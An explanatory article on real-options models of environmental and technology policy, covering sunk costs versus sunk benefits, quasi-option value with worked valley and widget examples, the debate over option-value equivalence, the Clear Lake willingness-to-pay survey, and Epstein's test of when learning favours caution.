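# Two-sided irreversibility in real-options models of environmental and technology policy

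## Why the timing of a decision matters when it cannot be undone

Some public decisions are hard or impossible to reverse. A government that orders an industry to install pollution equipment will not recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, but one that waits may be unable to repair the damage if the pollution proves worse than expected. Economists study such decisions with real-options models, which put a value on the freedom to choose when to act, much as traders put a price on the right to buy a share later. The models grew out of environmental economics and the theory of business investment, and researchers have since applied them to genetically modified crops, medical treatments and artificial intelligence. Irreversibility is two-sided when both acting and waiting have effects that are impossible, expensive or slow to undo.

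A regulator might have to decide whether to make coal-burning power plants install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. Sulphur dioxide harms people's health directly and makes lakes and rivers acidic. The regulator can require the scrubbers now or reconsider in ten years.

### What the net present value rule leaves out

Under the textbook net present value rule, a policy is worth adopting if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, both measured in today's money. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes how an introductory course would teach this rule using acid rain, with scrubbers as one of the costs, and how a good student would start to doubt it. Nearly everyone agrees that acid rain is harmful, but there is very little agreement on how harmful. The price of a scrubber is known today but uncertain ten years from now.

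American federal agencies work under a version of this rule. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, traces it in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) to a 1993 executive order that directs agencies to choose the approach with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. The detailed guidance is in Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003, replaced in November 2023 and reinstated in February 2025.

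Discounting converts future benefits into today's money by reducing their value by a set percentage for each year of delay, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. By Pindyck's figures, a benefit of $100 fifty years from now is worth about $37 today at a discount rate of 2 percent and only $14 at 4 percent. If the benefit is a hundred years away, those values fall to $14 and $2. The Office of Management and Budget has suggested rates of 3 and 7 percent for regulatory analysis, and at 7 percent, $100 fifty years from now is worth a little over $3 today. The choice between two reasonable discount rates can therefore determine by itself whether a policy against slow, lasting harm passes a cost-benefit test. A higher rate also makes it more attractive to postpone a cost, because the same future payment is worth less today.

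Even when the discount rate is agreed, the net present value rule can favour acting now when waiting would be better. Suppose, for illustration, that the scrubbers cost $100 million and would prevent either $180 million or $40 million of harm in present value, with equal probability. The expected benefit is $110 million and the net present value is $10 million, so under the rule the regulator should require scrubbers now. But suppose ten years of research will reveal how large the harm is. A regulator who waits can then require scrubbers only if the harm is high, and so avoids an even chance of spending $100 million to prevent $40 million of harm. If the delay cost nothing, waiting would offer an even chance of an $80 million net gain, worth $40 million on average, compared with $10 million from acting now.

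If the harm is high, part of the $180 million in damage will occur during the ten years before the scrubbers are installed. Ignoring the interest saved by paying later, the regulator should wait only if that part is below $60 million, and otherwise act at once.

Comparing scrubbers now with no scrubbers ever leaves out the option of installing them later. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) distinguishes the conventional question of whether to adopt a policy from the question of when to adopt it, if ever. The second question is better when irreversibility is present, because adopting the policy today has to be compared with adopting it in later years as well as with doing nothing.

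### Three conditions that make timing matter

The timing of a decision matters in its own right only when three conditions all hold: the future is uncertain, the decision is at least partly irreversible, and the decision-maker can delay. Pindyck and the Princeton economist Avinash Dixit set out these conditions in their account of business investment. The Center for Growth and Opportunity argues in *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* that they also apply to decisions to regulate.

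Irreversibility would not be a problem if there were no uncertainty. Pindyck imagines a wilderness that a developer wants to turn into a resort, and supposes that society knows the exact value of each use in each of the next 200 years and the correct discount rates. Society could then calculate once which use is better and choose it. The loss of the wilderness might be permanent, but nobody would later learn anything that made them regret it.

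Real regulators face two kinds of uncertainty, which Pindyck (1998) distinguishes in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Ecological uncertainty concerns what nature will do, for instance how acid a lake will become at a given level of emissions. Economic uncertainty concerns what that change will cost people. Either can justify delaying a decision, but according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing unless it brings information that reduces the uncertainty.

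Neither the spending on scrubbers nor the damage to lakes would be irreversible if power companies could return the scrubbers for a full refund and lakes recovered on the day emissions stopped. The regulator could then follow the best estimate each year and correct any mistake the next, so a mistake would cause losses for only one year.

Finally, the argument depends on the ability to delay. If the law gave the regulator only one chance to require scrubbers, now or never, there would be no later choice to protect, and the net present value rule would give the right answer even under heavy uncertainty. Pindyck argues that environmental policy is rarely now or never, since a government can usually wait for more information or begin with a limited policy.

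When all three conditions hold, the regulator resembles the owner of a financial option. A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price up to some date. An owner who uses the option gets the share but can no longer walk away if the share price falls. Anthony Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares a firm's opportunity to build a factory to a call option, with the cost of the factory as the fixed price and its uncertain earnings as the share. Waiting also has a cost when the share pays dividends, because the option's owner does not receive them. For the regulator, the harm that scrubbers would have prevented in the meantime corresponds to the missed dividends.

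The American clean-air legislation of 1990 let power companies cover their emissions with tradable allowances instead of installing scrubbers. In *Option Value of Emission Allowances*, Chao and Wilson modelled this choice and found that greater uncertainty about the market reduces investment in scrubbers. A company can adjust its allowance purchases as conditions change, but not its investment in a scrubber, so it may be worth paying more for an allowance than the same reduction in emissions would cost with a scrubber.

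### Two irreversibilities that push in opposite directions

A sunk cost cannot be recovered by reversing the decision. The cost of a sulphur scrubber is largely sunk because the scrubber has little use away from the plant it was built for. Sunk costs favour waiting. If sulphur later turns out to do little harm, society cannot recover the money spent on unnecessary scrubbers, which it would still have if the regulator had waited. The net present value rule ignores this advantage of waiting, so in Pindyck's analysis it is biased towards adopting policies too early.

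Lasting damage, by contrast, is a reason to act sooner. Many pollutants are stock pollutants, which accumulate, so the damage depends on the total amount present and not only on this year's emissions. When the decay rate (the share of the stock that disappears each year) is low, emissions released during a delay remain long after the policy begins. If the pollutant then turns out to be worse than expected, even a very strict policy will take many years to bring the stock down. Acting now avoids damage that acting later could not repair, a gain Pindyck calls a sunk benefit. The net present value rule leaves out this benefit as well, so it is also biased against adopting policies, and a policy that fails it may still be worth adopting at once.

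So the same rule errs in both directions, and its net error depends on the case. But much of the early environmental literature considered only one side. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, justified this with the example of the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which could also be used to generate electricity. A legislature can repeal a law that protects the geysers, but a decision to exploit them is final, because drawing off the hot water would in time end the eruptions and no technology could bring them back. Fisher and Krutilla knew that money put into a specialised plant is sunk too, but they thought this mattered only to the investor and was negligible for the economy as a whole, like the death of one animal in a healthy population.

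That argument is persuasive for a single power station in a park, but much less so for a regulation that makes every coal-burning utility in a country install scrubbers, or a climate policy that makes whole industries replace their machinery. In those cases society bears the sunk cost, which is a direct result of the policy under discussion.

Waiting protects the geysers in the Yellowstone case, but it lets pollution from power plants continue. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, called this a sin of omission, since the irreversible step is the failure to control pollution. They argued that an asymmetry favours control, because a society that controls pollution and later finds it harmless can always resume polluting, but no society can restore an ecosystem that has collapsed. However, money already spent on treatment plants and scrubbers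 cannot be recovered. Once that expense is counted, the asymmetry no longer settles whether to control pollution now or wait.

### Irreversibility is a matter of degree

Few effects are wholly reversible or wholly permanent. The OECD chapter describes "many gradations of irreversibility" and gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming, where a secondary forest may grow back that looks much the same but differs in its ecology. Fisher and Krutilla judge irreversibility by the time and cost of restoration. A clear-cut forest may need centuries to return to its original state, and a decision whose effects take that long or cost too much to reverse deserves the same care as one that is strictly permanent. Fisher and Hanemann go further and treat permanent damage as the extreme case of a slow recovery, with an infinite delay.

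The decay rate of a stock pollutant measures how reversible its buildup is. In one of his models, Pindyck uses a rate of 2 percent a year, at which half the stock is gone after about 35 years. He notes that this is too high for greenhouse gases, for which he cites a consensus estimate nearer half a percent, at which losing half the stock takes almost 140 years. The 2 percent rate is too low for acid in lakes. By this measure, the effects of ten more years without scrubbers would be easier to reverse than those of ten more years of unchecked carbon emissions.

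Species lost from polluted water may not return even when the concentration of the pollutant falls. Fisher and Hanemann describe so-called dead lakes, which are full of algae because they receive too many nutrients. When the inflow stops, the algae decline slowly. The trout may return only after many years, or never, because a less desirable species has taken their place.

Whether a decision is reversible depends on what people value as well as what is physically possible. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a steel mill on the edge of a lake, which its owners could later convert into a non-polluting bowling alley. The decision to build the mill is technically reversible, but it is economically irreversible if nobody expects that the conversion could ever be worth its cost. In their view, the economic sense of irreversibility should guide the decision.

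Policy costs also vary in how reversible they are. If a utility has committed to buying low-sulphur coal, the extra price of the coal is a sunk cost, just as the price of a scrubber would be, even though the payments are spread over years. If the utility can stop buying the expensive coal when the rule is repealed, it avoids the remaining extra cost, and the case for waiting is weaker.

### How the two sides came together

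The idea that keeping a choice open has value entered environmental economics in the 1960s, in debates over preserving natural areas. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, used formal models to show that the prospect of learning more can be a reason to hold back from an irreversible development. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, surveyed a growing literature on a similar problem in business, where firms cannot recover what they invest but can delay investing until they learn more. In 1994 he and Dixit published *Investment Under Uncertainty*, the standard book on real options. Fisher later argued that the environmental and financial versions of option value are formally equivalent, though more recent work treats them as distinct but related. Separate 1992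 models by Charles Kolstad and Darryll Hendricks had already combined sunk policy costs with a long-lasting pollutant. From the mid-1990s Pindyck made this combination his main subject, beginning with *Sunk costs and sunk benefits in environmental policy*, and gave the two opposing forces the names still used today.

By then, good theories supported opposite conclusions. People worried about wasted investment could cite the value of waiting to argue for delay, while people worried about permanent damage could cite the value of keeping nature intact to argue for acting sooner. This left open what a decision-maker should do when acting closes off some options and waiting closes off others.

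## The value of learning before an irreversible step

The first formal models dealt with only one of these irreversibilities, the permanent loss of wild land to development, so a planner who waited gave up only the income from the waiting period. The idea came partly from a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. As Costello and Kolstad (2015) recount in *Mining with Environmental Risk*, a cost-benefit analysis of the dam showed positive expected net benefits even after allowing for uncertainty. But the analysis left out the loss of flexibility, because once the dam was built, nobody could act on later information about the value of the free-flowing river. The 1974 models of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry (*Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*) measure that loss.

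### A valley, two dates and news in between

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a compact version of the model. A planner decides today whether to develop a valley or preserve it. Development is permanent, so the planner decides again later only if the valley is still intact. The planner knows what each use is worth in the first period but learns what each is worth in the second only just before the second decision. This information arrives whether or not the valley has been developed, so the planner learns by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann have in mind research into the medicinal properties of a wild species, which does not depend on developing its habitat.

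As an illustration, suppose a developed valley will be worth 60 in the second period, and a preserved valley will be worth 100 if its plants prove medically useful and 10 if they do not. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the preserved valley will be worth 55 on average. Let g be the value of development minus the value of preservation in the first period alone. All values are in today's money.

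Under the net present value rule, the planner compares developing now with never developing. Development gains g in the first period and an average of 5 in the second, so the planner develops if g is above −5, including cases where preservation is slightly better today.

A planner who knows that development can wait, but expects no new information, can preserve the valley today without giving up the 60, because development is still possible at the second date. Today's choice therefore affects only the first period, and the planner develops now if g is above 0.

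A planner who also expects to learn whether the plants are useful can do better still by waiting. If they are, the planner preserves the valley, which is worth 100, and if not, the planner develops it and collects 60. Waiting is therefore worth 80 on average, against 60 from developing today, so developing today makes sense only if g is above 20.

That 20 is the quasi-option value. If D and S are the second-period values of a developed and a preserved valley, and E stands for the average over what might happen, then

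quasi-option value = E[max(D, S)] − max(E[D], E[S]).

The first term is the average payoff when the planner makes the best choice after receiving the news, and the second is the highest average payoff from a choice made without it. The difference is never negative (Jensen's inequality), because a planner who receives news can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The calculation does not assume risk aversion. The planner in the example cares only about average payoffs, but still requires 20 more from immediate development than a planner who expects to learn nothing.

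This result, which economists call the irreversibility effect, holds for an all-or-nothing choice like this one. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, found that some of the conclusions change when the planner can develop any fraction of the land. There are other exceptions, such as when the planner can learn only by developing the land.

A planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages, as cost-benefit analysts commonly do, will develop too readily. Arrow and Fisher thought of quasi-option value as a kind of notional tax on development that would lead this planner to the right decision. In the valley, the tax would be 20. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong, only that irreversibility lowers their benefits,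 which the planner then weighs against costs as usual. If g were 30, the planner should develop the valley at once, despite an even chance of regretting it.

Quasi-option value has "quasi" in its name because economists were already using "option value" for a premium that people might pay because they dislike risk. That premium can be positive or negative and need not depend on learning.

Hanemann later interpreted quasi-option value as the value of information on the condition that the planner does not develop today, and most economists now use this interpretation. If the planner is going to develop today in any case, news that arrives tomorrow is worth nothing, because there is no decision left for it to change. But quasi-option value is still positive, since it measures what the news would have been worth had the planner waited. Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is never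 smaller than the ordinary value of information and is sometimes larger.

### Traeger's three option values

The valley produced three different thresholds for g, and the steps between them correspond to two separate gains from holding off. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives each gain a name and relates both to the option value of Dixit and Pindyck. The method works for any irreversible project, whether it destroys a habitat or sinks money into a factory. It needs four present values, all calculated today:

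- A, the value of acting now;
- N, the value of never acting;
- P, the value of holding off now and choosing later with no new information;
- L, the value of holding off now and choosing later after learning the truth.

From these come the following definitions:

- net present value = A − N
- simple option value = P − N
- quasi-option value = L − P
- real-option value = max(A, L) − max(A, N)

Simple option value is the value of being able to act later, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Quasi-option value is the value that learning adds. Real-option value is the difference in value between the best plan when waiting is possible and the best plan when the choice is now or never.

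Traeger's rule takes one line of algebra. Acting now is best when A is greater than L. Subtracting N from both sides, and splitting L − N into (L − P) + (P − N), gives: act now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

In the valley, net present value is g + 5, quasi-option value is 20 and simple option value is 5. Developing now is optimal only if net present value exceeds the sum of the two option values, which again gives a threshold of 20 for g. An analyst who compared net present value with quasi-option value alone would develop the valley at any g above 15, because that comparison ignores the planner's ability to wait and still develop later.

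Traeger considers a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. The planner can carry it out now or later, after learning which payoff is true. Waiting delays both the cost and the payoff, so both are multiplied by a discount factor b, the value today of 1 received at the later date.

Acting now costs 1 for an average payoff of 2, so A is 1. Never acting is worth 0, so the net present value is also 1, and under the ordinary rule the planner should go ahead. Postponing without learning yields the same expected gain of 1, but later, so P and the simple option value are both b. If the planner postpones and learns, the project goes ahead only when the payoff is 4, which gives an even chance of a discounted gain of 3, so L is 3b/2. The quasi-option value is 3b/2 minus b, or b/2. This equals the discounted expected loss that learning avoids, since without it the planner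 has an even chance of spending 1 for nothing.

Postponing is better when b + b/2 > 1, or b > 2/3. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, b falls to 2/3 after a little more than ten years, and at 7 percent, after about six. If it will take longer than that to learn whether the project is worthwhile, the planner should act now, even though half of all such projects will turn out to be worthless.

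The real-option value in this example is 3b/2 − 1 when b is above 2/3, and zero otherwise. Using it gives the same outcome by a different procedure. The planner should wait if the value is positive, and can apply the net present value rule if it is zero. Traeger considers this the more direct way to reach a decision, while the other two values are more useful for understanding what the decision depends on, because they separate the gain from learning from the loss caused by delay.

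### Are the two option values the same?

For some years environmental economists disagreed about whether quasi-option value and real-option value were the same concept. The disagreement mattered because Dixit and Pindyck's book contained many results about investment, and Fisher hoped that proving the two concepts equivalent would give environmental economists a "license" to use those results.

Fisher's argument, circulated in 1997 and published in 2000, starts from Dixit and Pindyck's comparison between an investor who can wait and one who cannot. For the investor who cannot wait, the alternative to investing is to do nothing forever, which has value N. Fisher replaced N with P because a valley left alone today can still be developed later. He then cancelled the value of acting now from both sides, which left L − P, the quasi-option value. But this cancellation is valid only if the planner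 would wait even without expecting new information. Otherwise, the value of acting now remains in the expression.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected the claim that the two values are equivalent. They split real-option value into the quasi-option value and the effect of postponement without learning, P − A. In Traeger's example, this effect is b − 1, a loss, because the planner receives an expected gain of 1 later than necessary. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, replied that each side had considered only one case. Fisher had tacitly assumed that the uninformed planner waits, while Mensink and Requate had tacitly assumed that the uninformed planner acts. Traeger's general formula covers both cases. Fisher had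 already conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

The same paper applies both measures to Dixit and Pindyck's textbook example, a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year the price will be permanently either 300 or 100, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10 percent. Building now has a net present value of 600. Committing today to build next year is worth 545. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773. The real-option value is 773 − 600, or 173, and the quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or 227 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

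| Project | Net present value | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Real-option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traeger, payoff 4 or 0, b = 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | Act now |
| Traeger, payoff 4 or 0, b = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| Traeger, payoff 2 or 0, b = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
| Widget factory | 600 | 545 | 227 | 173 | Wait |

The two values are equal in the third row, where the project has no expected gain and the only reason to keep considering it is the chance of good news. They differ when the project has a positive expected gain, because real-option value is the gain from learning minus the cost of delay.

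Confusing the two therefore leads to double counting. The advantage of waiting to build the widget factory is 173. An analyst who added the quasi-option value of 227 as a further benefit would count the same learning twice and get 400. The analyst would still correctly decide to wait, but in the first row of the table the same mistake leads to the wrong decision. Waiting with the prospect of news is worth 0.9 there and acting now is worth 1, so adding the quasi-option value of 0.3 to the 0.9 makes waiting look better when it is worse. In Traeger's example, the mistake reverses the correct choice whenever b is between 1/2 and 2/3.

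The opposite error is also easy to make. The widget factory's real-option value of 173 is what remains after the net present value of 600 has been subtracted. Someone who treats the 173 as a cost of investing and compares it with the 600 will build at once and lose 173.

In 1985 Fisher and Hanemann warned against counting quasi-option value as an additional benefit. They were responding to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued that it could be negative. They thought Freeman had confused it with the whole net benefit of preservation, L − A, which can have either sign. But they agreed with him that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it to an analysis, because calculating it requires an analysis that already allows for learning. The OECD chapter likewise excludes it from total economic value, the sum of everything people value in an environmental asset,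 and notes that the literature often includes it.

Writers still use "quasi-option value" and "real-option value" inconsistently. The OECD chapter cites Traeger for the distinction, but its own formula for quasi-option value takes the value of waiting and subtracts the value of developing now or of preserving permanently, whichever is larger. By Traeger's definitions, this difference is the real-option value whenever waiting is the better choice. Readers of a published "quasi-option value" therefore need to check what was subtracted.

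### How large the value has proved in practice

Costello and Kolstad doubt that quasi-option value changes many decisions. It favours postponing a project, but if a dam's expected benefits are far above its expected costs, the effect is too small to change the decision. In their view, it matters in practice only for projects whose expected benefits slightly exceed their expected costs.

They make an exception for mines. Under Harold Hotelling's 1931 rule, the profit from extracting an exhaustible resource tends to rise at the rate of interest, so a marginal mine, one that only just pays, is worth about as much today whether it opens now or later. In Traeger's terms, its simple option value then equals its net present value, so any positive quasi-option value justifies delay. Delaying a dam reduces its value, because each year of delay loses a year of electricity.

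Few researchers have tried to put figures on real cases. Fisher and Hanemann gave an example, which they called partly realistic and partly hypothetical, about a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, the plant grows back every year, and breeders hoped to transfer this trait to commercial varieties. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion a year, the gain to American farmers and consumers if corn became much cheaper to grow. They assumed a 90 percent chance that development would bring a benefit, with a maximum of $7 billion.

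On those assumptions, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, about a tenth of the expected benefit of development. That is a large sum for one tract of mountain, but it depends on guesses about the odds and the maximum benefits, and Fisher and Hanemann presented the exercise to demonstrate the method.

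In *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002) asked how much primary rainforest the humid part of the country should keep. They used stochastic dynamic programming, a technique that works backwards from the future to find the best decision at each date for every way that uncertain values might develop. The uncertain value was the forest's nonuse benefit, meaning what it is worth to people who never log, farm or visit it. Uncertainty about this benefit substantially affected how much forest was worth keeping, but it mattered less than whether the benefit was rising over time and whether other countries paid Costa Rica for the benefits they received from its forests. Bulte and colleagues concluded that without such payments, further clearing might be justified.

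The OECD chapter concludes from this that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, and mentions a 1996 study with a consistent result. Two studies of forests are not much to generalise from, but the finding is believable, because leaving out most of a forest's value will cause a larger error than leaving out the chance to learn about it.

A survey in Iowa produced a much larger estimate. In the autumn of 2000, researchers mailed a questionnaire to 900 households in the two towns on the shore of Clear Lake, which has frequent algae blooms. It asked residents whether they would vote for a clean-up plan at a stated cost to their household. Some read that this was their last chance to vote. Others read that if the plan was voted down, scientists would study the lake for one or five years and residents would then vote again. The uncertainty about the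 plan's results also varied. Some residents read that the water would become clear to a depth of 6 to 8 feet, and others read that the depth could be anywhere between 2 and 12 feet.

Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling had predicted that people with a second chance would pay less now, because committing to the plan means giving up the opportunity to learn. They called the difference a commitment cost. *The Effect of Future Availability of Information on Willingness to Pay* (Corrigan 2001) analysed 314 usable answers and supported the prediction. Average willingness to pay was $1,152 among residents who had one chance to vote and $665, about 42 percent less, among those who could wait. A later analysis by Corrigan, Kling and Zhao, *Willingness to Pay and the Cost of Commitment*, also found that commitment costs can form part of stated willingness to pay. According to the OECD chapter, it drew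 on 158 respondents and put the cost of committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, at over 75 percent of average willingness to pay.

There are good reasons not to rely on that percentage. The OECD chapter describes the sample as rather small. Corrigan's earlier estimates were imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of $938 to $3,525 for residents with one vote and $489 to $2,386 for those with two. Respondents were older, more educated and more often male than the county's population, and they did not pay real money.

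One result also went against the theory, which predicts that more uncertainty makes learning more valuable and so lowers what people will pay now. The drop was $659 when the outcome of the clean-up was fairly certain, but only $251, which was not statistically significant, when it was very uncertain. Corrigan suggests that residents were mainly unsure how much they would enjoy a cleaner lake, an uncertainty the survey could not vary. This explanation may be right, but it was proposed after the results were known.

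The survey also cannot show how much of the commitment cost was due to learning, because every version that gave residents a second vote also promised them new research. In Traeger's terms, the commitment cost combines quasi-option value, which comes from learning, with simple option value, which comes from the freedom to decide later.

At Clear Lake, unlike in the valley, the step that residents could not take back was paying for the clean-up, so the value of learning favoured leaving the water dirty for longer. In Sardinia, by contrast, the OECD chapter reports that city residents who heard that scientists might learn more about a nearby coastal wetland were willing to pay extra for cautious plans that avoided irreversible effects. Corrigan warns that a survey has to match the decision people face. If bulldozers are about to arrive in a wilderness, there will be no second vote on saving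 it, so the right figure to use is what people would pay when the choice is now or never.

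## When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

In the valley example, a planner who expects new information is slower to develop than one who expects none. But expecting to learn more is not always a reason to hold back from irreversible steps. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) found ordinary economic problems in which the prospect of learning can have the opposite effect, and gave a test for predicting its direction.

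### Epstein's test

Suppose a decision-maker chooses an amount x today, receives some news and then makes a second choice. Let π stand for the decision-maker's beliefs after the news, meaning the probability of each possible state of the world. Let J(x, π) be the expected value of the whole plan when the second choice is the best one available. The slope ∂J/∂x is then the marginal value of today's commitment, or the gain from committing slightly more. Epstein's theorem depends on how this slope varies with beliefs:

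- If ∂J/∂x is concave in π, better information lowers today's x or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂x is convex in π, better information raises x or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, some improvements in information raise x and others lower it.

The proof uses the fact that the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs equals today's belief, because nobody can expect news to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. Better information spreads tomorrow's beliefs more widely around that average, which lowers the average of a concave function of those beliefs and raises the average of a convex one. The best x is the amount at which the marginal value of commitment averages zero, so if better information lowers that average, the decision-maker should commit less.

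An all-or-nothing choice has no slope, but the difference between committing and not committing can take its place. A developed valley was worth 60 at the second date, and a preserved one 100 if its plants proved useful and 10 if not. Let p be the planner's belief, after the news, that the plants are useful. A planner who preserved the valley can now choose the better of 60 and 10 + 90p, so the second-period gain from having developed it is

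60 − max(60, 10 + 90p) = min(0, 50 − 90p).

This gain is zero until p reaches 5/9, then falls linearly to −40 at p = 1, so it is concave. With no news, p stays at 1/2 and the gain is 0. If the news moves p to either 0.3 or 0.7, the average gain is −6.5. If the news is conclusive, the average gain is −20, the same quasi-option value as before. News that could move p only to 0.45 or 0.55 has no effect, because the planner would develop the valley at the second date either way.

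Any all-or-nothing choice passes the test if one option fixes everything that follows and the other leaves the choice open. The expected value of the fixed option is linear in beliefs. The expected value of the open option is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex. The first value minus the second is therefore concave.

This reasoning does not carry over to a choice in which both options have effects that are hard to reverse. Fisher and Hanemann showed in 1986 that, for a yes-or-no decision to control pollution, the prospect of new information strengthens the case for control when that information would be worth more with control in place than without it. When both the spending and the damage are hard to reverse, the information can be worth more with control or without it.

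### Choices of degree

A choice about how much to do can also pass the test. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways and can pave more later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The prospect of better information can reduce the amount paved today but never increases it. Today's decision affects the second period only by limiting how much farmland the planner can keep, and that limit matters only if the new information favours farms.

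Graham-Tomasi proved a similar result by a different method in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (1985) and, in *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), extended it to many periods and to resources that grow back. The extension also makes clear that better information matters only if some possible messages would make the planner regret earlier development and others would not.

The prospect of learning need not favour caution when the amount committed today also changes the value of later choices. Decisions remain after either a larger or a slightly smaller commitment, so the value of each is convex in beliefs, but the difference between two convex functions can curve either way.

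Epstein shows this with a person who divides a sum of money between three periods. Although spending is irreversible, the prospect of news about investment returns need not make the person spend less now. Suppose, for illustration, that the person starts with 100 and that savings keep their value until the second period. Any money left after second-period spending either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal odds, and the person may learn which before deciding how much to spend in that period.

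The effect of this news depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person spends more. Doubling a person's spending halves that value if the coefficient is 1 and reduces it to a quarter if the coefficient is 2.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Savings in the first period, no news expected | Savings in the first period, news expected |
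|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

News lets the person use savings better, which is a reason to save more. But it also makes the later periods more comfortable on average, which is a reason to spend more now. The better use of savings matters more when the coefficient is below 1, the added comfort matters more when it is above 1, and the two effects cancel out at 1. The differences in this example are small, but their sign is enough to refute a general law.

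Epstein found a similar split for a firm that orders machines now and hires workers after learning more about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning makes the firm order fewer machines. If they cannot, the firm may order more, because without enough machines it could not take advantage of a high price.

Even when today's choice only limits tomorrow's, the irreversibility effect can fail if the benefit function has an unusual enough shape. Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1984 that in such problems the effect holds if the total value of today's choice rises to a single peak and then falls, a condition called strict quasi-concavity. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, describe their counterexample, in which the benefit of preservation in one of two equally likely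 states rises and falls like a wave. A planner who expects no news preserves about 8.9 units, while one who expects to learn the state preserves only about 7.9. The uninformed planner preserves more to get close to the second crest of the wave. The informed planner does not need to, because on learning that this state holds, they can develop some of the land and return to the first crest.

### A pollutant that accumulates

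Pollution resembles the savings problem more than the farmland problem, because today's emissions directly reduce later welfare. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied Epstein's test to a stock pollutant. In their model, society consumes an amount c₁ of a polluting good today and c₂ later. A fraction δ of today's pollution remains in the second period, and each unit of the accumulated stock then costs society an uncertain amount h of consumption. Society chooses c₁, receives scientific news about h and then chooses c₂, so as to maximise

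u(c₁) + E[max E v(c₂ − h(δc₁ + c₂))].

Here u and v measure the value of consumption in each period. The outer E averages over the possible news, and the inner E averages over the uncertainty about h that remains after the news. Gollier and colleagues begin by letting society remove as much of the pollutant as it likes in the second period, so no irreversibility constraint binds.

Better information then has two effects on today's pollution. It lets society match later consumption to the true harm, which makes the future richer on average and gives society less reason to limit pollution today. The strength of this wealth effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. But society also exposes itself to more of the pollutant after reassuring news than after alarming news, so its future welfare becomes less predictable in advance. A society that saves more when its future becomes riskier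 pollutes less today in response. The economist Miles Kimball named this trait prudence and measured it by P = −v‴/v″.

Gollier and colleagues found that the precautionary effect dominates only if prudence, P, is more than twice risk aversion, A. With constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption s, A = γ/s and P = (γ + 1)/s, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. The condition therefore holds only if doubling consumption reduces the value of an extra unit by less than half.

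This is a demanding condition. Many economists assume that people become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer, but that requires only that P be larger than A. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the high historical returns on shares would require a γ of about 30. Over most of that range, the prospect of learning is a reason to pollute more today. A society with a γ of 2 may still have good reason to cut its emissions, but it should cut them by less if it expects scientists to learn more.

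The condition determines whether better information reduces or increases pollution for a common family of utility functions, which includes those with constant γ, and for risks that are small or have only two possible outcomes. For other utility functions and unrestricted risks, Gollier and colleagues proved that no condition on attitudes to risk is enough, because one can always construct cases with either effect.

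They then added a real irreversibility by assuming that society cannot remove the pollutant faster than it decays. This strengthens the case for caution, since society may now receive alarming news and want a clean-up that is impossible. When P is at least 2A, the irreversibility effect and the precautionary effect both favour caution, at least for the utility functions and risks that the condition covers.

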